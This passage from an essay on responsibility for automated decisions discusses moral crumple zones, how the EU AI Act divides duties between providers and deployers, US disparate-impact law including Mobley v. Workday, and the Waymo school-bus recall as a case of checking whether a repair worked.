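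Even careful monitoring takes time, which limits this reply. If a gap affecting a small group opened in January, a conscientious employer with 10,000 applications a year might not detect it until September. The applicants it wrongly rejected in the meantime have a real complaint, yet the employer may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. So a responsibility gap remains, though a much smaller one than Matthias described.

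The remaining gap is in blame, which is only one part of responsibility. The employer can owe those applicants a fresh assessment even if it did nothing wrong. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but a law can separate them by specifying before release who must watch the system, explain its decisions and pay for its mistakes. A company that knows its duties in advance can raise its price, buy insurance or decline to sell, so it has less reason to complain that it is being punished for something it could not foresee.

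Matthias also mentions taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault across society. Sharing the cost compensates victims but gives the maker little reason to prevent the next accident. A duty placed on the maker does give it a reason, provided it can carry out that duty. An employer that leases software it cannot inspect is in a poor position to promise that the software will stay fair.

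The number of people involved adds a practical difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. A hiring decision may involve a model developer, a software vendor that wrote the prompt, an employer that chose the cut-off and a recruiter who clicked "approve".

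### Why the nearest operator takes the blame

In practice, people often blame someone, and it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the damage, which protects the technology.

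Elish's most detailed case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". Yet managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Designers had also built a control room that misled the operators.

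Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote about the crash, the driver faced possible criminal charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish does not claim that operators are always blameless. The workers at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, and a safety driver has a duty to watch the road. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their news coverage, which show how blame can shift but not how often it does.

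A recruiter who approves a program's shortlists could easily end up in the same position as the plant's operators. Suppose she sees a name, a score and a green or red mark for each of 300 applicants a day. Her screen doesn't show that the program has stopped recognising certain certificates. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer can point out that she approved every decision. A reviewer can fairly take responsibility only if she has the time, information and authority to disagree with the program.

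### Duties of makers and users under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is meant to assign these duties in advance. Its original text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), divides them between a system's provider, usually its maker, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most software for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness.

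| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examines the training and test data for bias and reduces it | Keeps the input data relevant and representative, where it controls them |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns overseers who have the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Operation | Collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and reports risks |
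| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities | Informs the provider first, then the authorities |

The requirement that overseers have authority partly addresses Elish's worry, but it does not limit how many applications one person may review in a day.

An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, takes on the provider's duties. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the original provider must then tell the employer about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This disclosure would help prevent transfer bias.

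The European Commission's *Article 10*, the rule on data, requires providers to examine their datasets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the provider intends the system to work. A company that trained a model only on patients in Boston would have trouble justifying its sale to hospitals in Madrid. But the rule concerns the data used to build and test a system, and a dataset that represents Madrid's patients well in the year of release may represent them poorly five years later.

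Two other rules deal more directly with what happens after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would clearly cover predictive policing software that updated itself after every patrol. It would less clearly cover software that was updated once a year using data from that year's patrols, even though the feedback loop is the same. Article 10 may help here, because it requires providers to look for such loops when they examine their data.

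Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors in their environment. That phrase sets no threshold. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

*Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to requiring the monitoring that changing conditions call for. Providers must systematically collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act. Some of the data may come from deployers. A provider needs data on ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, but an employer that holds such data under the Act's permission is not allowed to pass them on. The employer could presumably calculate the rates itself and share only the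 totals, but the permission does not oblige it to do so. A provider could therefore monitor its system extensively and still not learn that it had become unfair to one group.

### Later dates and an exemption for old systems

These duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it has little practical effect until they apply, because they define which systems are high-risk and what the provider has to monitor.

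The official reasons for the delay include late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. One of the late standards is prEN 18283, a draft by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC on managing bias in AI systems. A company that follows it can be presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act only after the standard is finished and the EU has listed it in its Official Journal. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

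The amended Act also has looser rules for older systems. If a provider puts a hiring program on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model without taking on these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

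The exemption sensibly spares products already in use from new paperwork, but it depends only on whether the design has changed, not on whether the applicants have. A program released in November 2027 could stop recognising the certificates of half a group's applicants in 2029 and remain exempt from these rules. Retraining it to fix the fault might bring it under the full set of duties if the change counted as significant, so some providers will have a reason to leave old programs alone. European discrimination law applies to the employer whether or not the program is exempt.

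### American law and hiring software

American law relies more on liability after harm occurs. The central question is usually whether an employer has broken a discrimination statute. A violation can be disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, or disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately and the employer cannot show that the job requires it.

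Bias that appears when conditions change is nearly always disparate impact, because nobody intended it. The federal government has largely stopped pursuing such cases. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The commission has also moved to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

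Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so agencies cannot repeal it, and applicants can still sue employers themselves. But applicants then have to find the pattern of bias without an agency's help, and they usually know only their own results.

Suing the employer also leaves out the company that made the software. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) describes a plaintiff's claim that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on whether a vendor can be liable for such screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims.

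In July 2024 the court let the main disparate-impact claims proceed. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the court reasoned that Workday could count as one if employers had given it the job of rejecting candidates. It did not accept Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

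The agency theory would place some of the responsibility on the vendor, which has much of the knowledge. A vendor that screens applicants for hundreds of employers can see a pattern that no single employer could detect, and it can correct the fault for all of them at once. But the theory depends on how much of the decision the employer has delegated. A vendor whose contracts describe its scores as only advice will argue that the employer made every decision, even if recruiters never look at anyone below the cut-off.

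California has gone further with regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025. They apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and extend the definition of an agent to those who screen applicants for an employer. Employers must keep related records for four years. The regulations do not require tests for bias, but they make such tests relevant in court, including how recent they were, their results and how the employer responded.

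The reference to recent tests matters most when conditions change. An employer that tested its program in 2024 and never again would have weak evidence about applicants it rejected in 2026. An employer that found a gap and ignored it might be worse off than if it had not tested, but one that never tested cannot safely claim it didn't know about the bias. New York City's audit law, by contrast, gives employers more of a financial reason not to look for bias.

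According to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), regulators are telling employers that they cannot escape liability just because an AI made or influenced a decision. In July 2026, California legislators were also considering bills that would impose new testing and transparency requirements on employers and developers.

### Checking a repair: Waymo and the school buses

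Knowing who is responsible does not guarantee that a repair will work. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, is an unusually clear test of this because it develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service. The case concerns a departure from the legal standard that drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. It is not evidence of bias against any group of people.

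Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, explains how the fault arose. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The feature then registered some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

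Waymo's response was fairly quick:

- On 22 September its monitoring recorded the first known case.
- In October its engineers found the cause, and NHTSA opened an inquiry.
- Between 5 and 17 November it installed a correction in every affected car.
- On 10 December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That is a different standard from the traffic code, because a car could do better than most people and still break the law.

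On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented, and whether the company had developed a fix. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were travelling to and from school. In early December, Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo believed its November updates had meaningfully improved performance.

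The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining several later incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026 and one on 14 January that involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. A single incident does not show that the cars treat disabled children worse. Testing for that would require comparing violation rates across many encounters with buses on such routes and with other school buses.

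On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

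The timing of the incidents is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough on its own to judge the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose the cars met 10,000 stopped school buses before the fix and committed 20 violations, then met 100,000 afterwards and committed 30. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2 per 1,000 encounters to 0.3. Judging the fix therefore requires the number of encounters as well as the number of violations. It also requires data from months when school is in session, since a check in July would find few violations because few school buses were running.

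Even if the rate fell sharply, the cause of the remaining violations would still be unknown. The recall corrected one error, in which the software wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus. If other errors can also make a car pass a bus, the correction could have worked as designed while some violations continued.

An employer that repairs a biased program faces the same difficulties. Suppose it adds the new certificate names and the group's selection rate rises from 20% to 26%, still below the 30% recorded before the colleges changed the names. The repair may have been incomplete, or the group's recent applicants may have been less qualified. To tell these apart, the employer could run the old and repaired versions on the same applications and have recruiters assess a random sample of those that the new version still rejects. The employer has to plan this check before it makes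 the repair because nobody outside the company can see a wrongly rejected application, whereas the school district could count violations that anyone beside the road could see, such as a car passing a bus.
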